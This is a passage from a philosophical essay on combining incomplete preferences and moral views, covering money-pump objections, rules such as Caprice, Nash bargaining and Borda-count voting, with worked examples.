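| Functions averaged | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| x with x | 4.5 | 1 |
| y with y | 0 | 2 |
| x with y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y with x | 2 | 1.5 |

If we use only the first two rows, each act is best once, so both are permissible. If we use only the last two, A is best both times, so only A is permissible. Neither theory determines which of its functions goes with which of the other's. Including all four combinations avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can discard a real connection between the theories. For instance, two theories may agree about self-realisation while only one also values happiness. That theory should then give a happy life a higher value than the other does, however we sharpen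 the two, but some combinations will reverse this.

Differences in belief make compromise harder still. Suppose a couple are considering a $200 pump for their cellar. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood and values the contents at $1,000, so the pump is worth $100 to her. He thinks there is a 90% chance but values the contents at $100, so it is worth $90 to him. Both reject it. But if we average their beliefs and their values separately, we get a 50% chance of losing $550, which makes the pump worth $275, so the compromise would be to buy it.

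In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) show that if two people differ in both beliefs and values but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way, the only belief–value pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the two they started with. Because no compromise pair exists, the paper represents incomplete preferences by sets of belief–value pairs. Something similar could happen within one person, because the mental model behind her fear of alleys may contain different beliefs about crime from the model behind her love of night walks.

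### Being traded down

A common objection is that someone with gaps in her preferences is easy to exploit. Suppose she holds a voucher for the discounted Taiwanese meal. A trader offers her an Indian voucher for it, and she may accept because she ranks neither above the other. He then offers a full-price Taiwanese voucher for the Indian one, and she may accept again. She now holds a worse voucher than the one she started with. If she pays 50 cents to get her discount back, she is where she began but 50 cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the process.

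The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness and then derives the other axioms of expected utility with its help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes two replies. Elliott Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the discounted Taiwanese meal in the first trade, so she refuses the full-price one in the second. Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from such traders.

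A rule called Caprice also prevents the loss. It allows a series of choices only if at least one function in the set favours all of them. Only u₂ favours the first trade and only u₁ favours the second, so she may make either trade but not both. A rule that checked each trade separately would allow both.

All these rules make her past choices matter. If a friend had given her the Indian voucher, she could swap it for the full-price Taiwanese one, but because she gave up a better voucher to get it, she can't. Gustafsson's argument relies on the opposite principle, that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Broome thinks past choices matter. When someone chooses law over music, he says, she also chooses it over any worse musical career, so she can later switch to one of those only if she repudiates her first decision.

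Others have suggested that the choice itself changes the situation. A career usually succeeds only if the person sticks with it, and she may come to value it more once she has chosen it. Chang holds that when the original reasons don't settle the choice, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one option. These answers seem right for careers, but they don't replace a general rule, because some choices, such as between restaurant vouchers, don't need commitment.

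The trader's scheme therefore shows that a rational person needs a memory or a plan, but doesn't prove that she must rank everything. Even then, the gaps in her preferences may not last. Under Caprice, once she has swapped the discounted Taiwanese meal for the Indian one, only u₂ can justify her choices, and she has to follow it from then on. With a larger set of utility functions, each choice can eliminate more of them until perhaps one is left, and which one depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong wanted to fix a utility function in advance to avoid this kind of drift.

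Thornley's rule is less restrictive than Caprice. For example, she could still swap the Indian voucher for a Thai one worth 2 on both functions, because the Thai voucher isn't worse than anything she has turned down. Caprice would forbid the swap, since u₂ ranks the Indian voucher higher.

### Bargaining between preferences

Brian Tomasik suggested letting moral views with no common unit bargain with each other. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that doesn't depend on the units each party uses. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For each option, we multiply together the parties' gains over that point. The solution is the option with the largest product.

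Suppose someone wants both company and quiet this evening. She can have dinner with a group of friends or invite one friend round. If she can't decide, she will spend the evening alone in a noisy flat, which scores 0 for both company and quiet. The last column shows what happens if her sister would phone her when she is alone, which raises the disagreement point for company to 3.

| Option | Company | Quiet | Product, no phone call | Product, phone call |
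|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| One friend | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Without the phone call, inviting one friend wins. If we halve the company scores, the products fall to 8 and 10, and inviting one friend still wins. Adding the scores instead would have favoured dinner by 10 to 9 before the halving and one friend by 7 to 6 after it. But with the phone call, dinner wins under Nash's method, even though the call changes nothing about either option.

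Nash also allows the parties to agree on a gamble. The best gamble gives dinner a one-third chance without the phone call and a 71% chance with it, so the disagreement point still has a large effect. Options that nobody would choose have no effect unless they change that point, so adding a house fire to the list makes no difference, although it upset min–max normalisation.

When people negotiate, the disagreement point is often clear because each can walk away. One person's preferences have no equivalent of walking away, so somebody has to choose a baseline, perhaps the status quo or Armstrong's random dictator. Nash's method therefore needs a natural zero, as Armstrong's logarithmic rule did.

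Multiplying gains also gives weak preferences a veto. Suppose an evening satisfies every other preference very well, but satisfies a slight dislike of washing up no better than the disagreement point does. The gain for that preference is 0, so the whole product is 0. Multiplying also overcounts near-duplicates, because nine similar fears contribute nine factors to the product.

The method needs no common unit, but it still compares strengths. Doubling one preference's gain always makes up for halving another's, whether the preferences concern company at the cinema or torture. We could give company more influence by cubing its gain. Without the phone call, dinner would then win by 1,024 to 320. But choosing the cube instead of the square requires judging how much company matters relative to quiet, and bargaining was supposed to avoid that judgement.

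### Voting between views that only rank

If views provide only rankings, we can treat them as voters. William MacAskill proposed this for moral theories, weighting each theory's votes by its probability. He favours a form of the Borda count, in which an option gets one point from each view for every option ranked below it. *Moral Uncertainty* has a chapter on the analogy with voting.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to England to join the Free French Forces. Suppose he gives 65% of the weight to his duty to his mother and 35% to his duty to his country. With only two options, staying wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Now suppose he could travel on good or bad forged papers, and the bad papers rank below the good ones under both duties.

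| Option | Duty to mother (0.65) | Duty to country (0.35) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Go, good papers | 1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Go, bad papers | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

Going on good papers now wins because he could also go on bad ones, which nobody recommends. That option adds a place between "go, good papers" and "stay" in the second ranking, and the count treats the extra place as evidence of a stronger preference.

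One remedy is to make similar options share a single option's influence. Suppose each way of going counts as half an option, and an option's score on each view is the share of options below it minus the share above. Staying then totals 0.30 and going on good papers totals 0.20, so staying wins again. But if the duty to his mother had only 60% of the weight, going would win by 0.30 to 0.20, even though staying would still win with just two options. Someone also has to decide which options are similar enough to share influence.

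Weighted majority votes between pairs of options avoid this dependence on extra options, but they can produce cycles, as they did with theories R, S and T earlier. The Borda count avoids cycles by treating the steps between adjacent places in a ranking as equal, which imposes the numerical scale that Carr said such views don't have.

Partial preferences are also harder to weight than moral theories. A moral theory's weight can be the probability that it is true, which can be estimated without comparing its stakes with another theory's. A wish for company isn't true or false, so its weight has to represent its strength. Giving every preference an equal vote doesn't avoid comparing strengths, since it counts a passing wish as much as a lifelong commitment.

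Combining rankings with numerical views is even harder. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney examines three general approaches: adding structure to the rankings, removing structure from the numerical views, and combining the views in several stages. He finds notable drawbacks in all three.

Carr has also proposed avoiding comparisons between theories by leaving theories out and assigning probabilities directly to how good an act really is. If a person thinks an act's true value is equally likely to be 3 or −1, its expected value is 1. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that comparisons of value still need to be justified. For example, if the 3 comes from thinking about loyalty and the −1 from thinking about honesty, the person needs a reason for putting both on the same scale.
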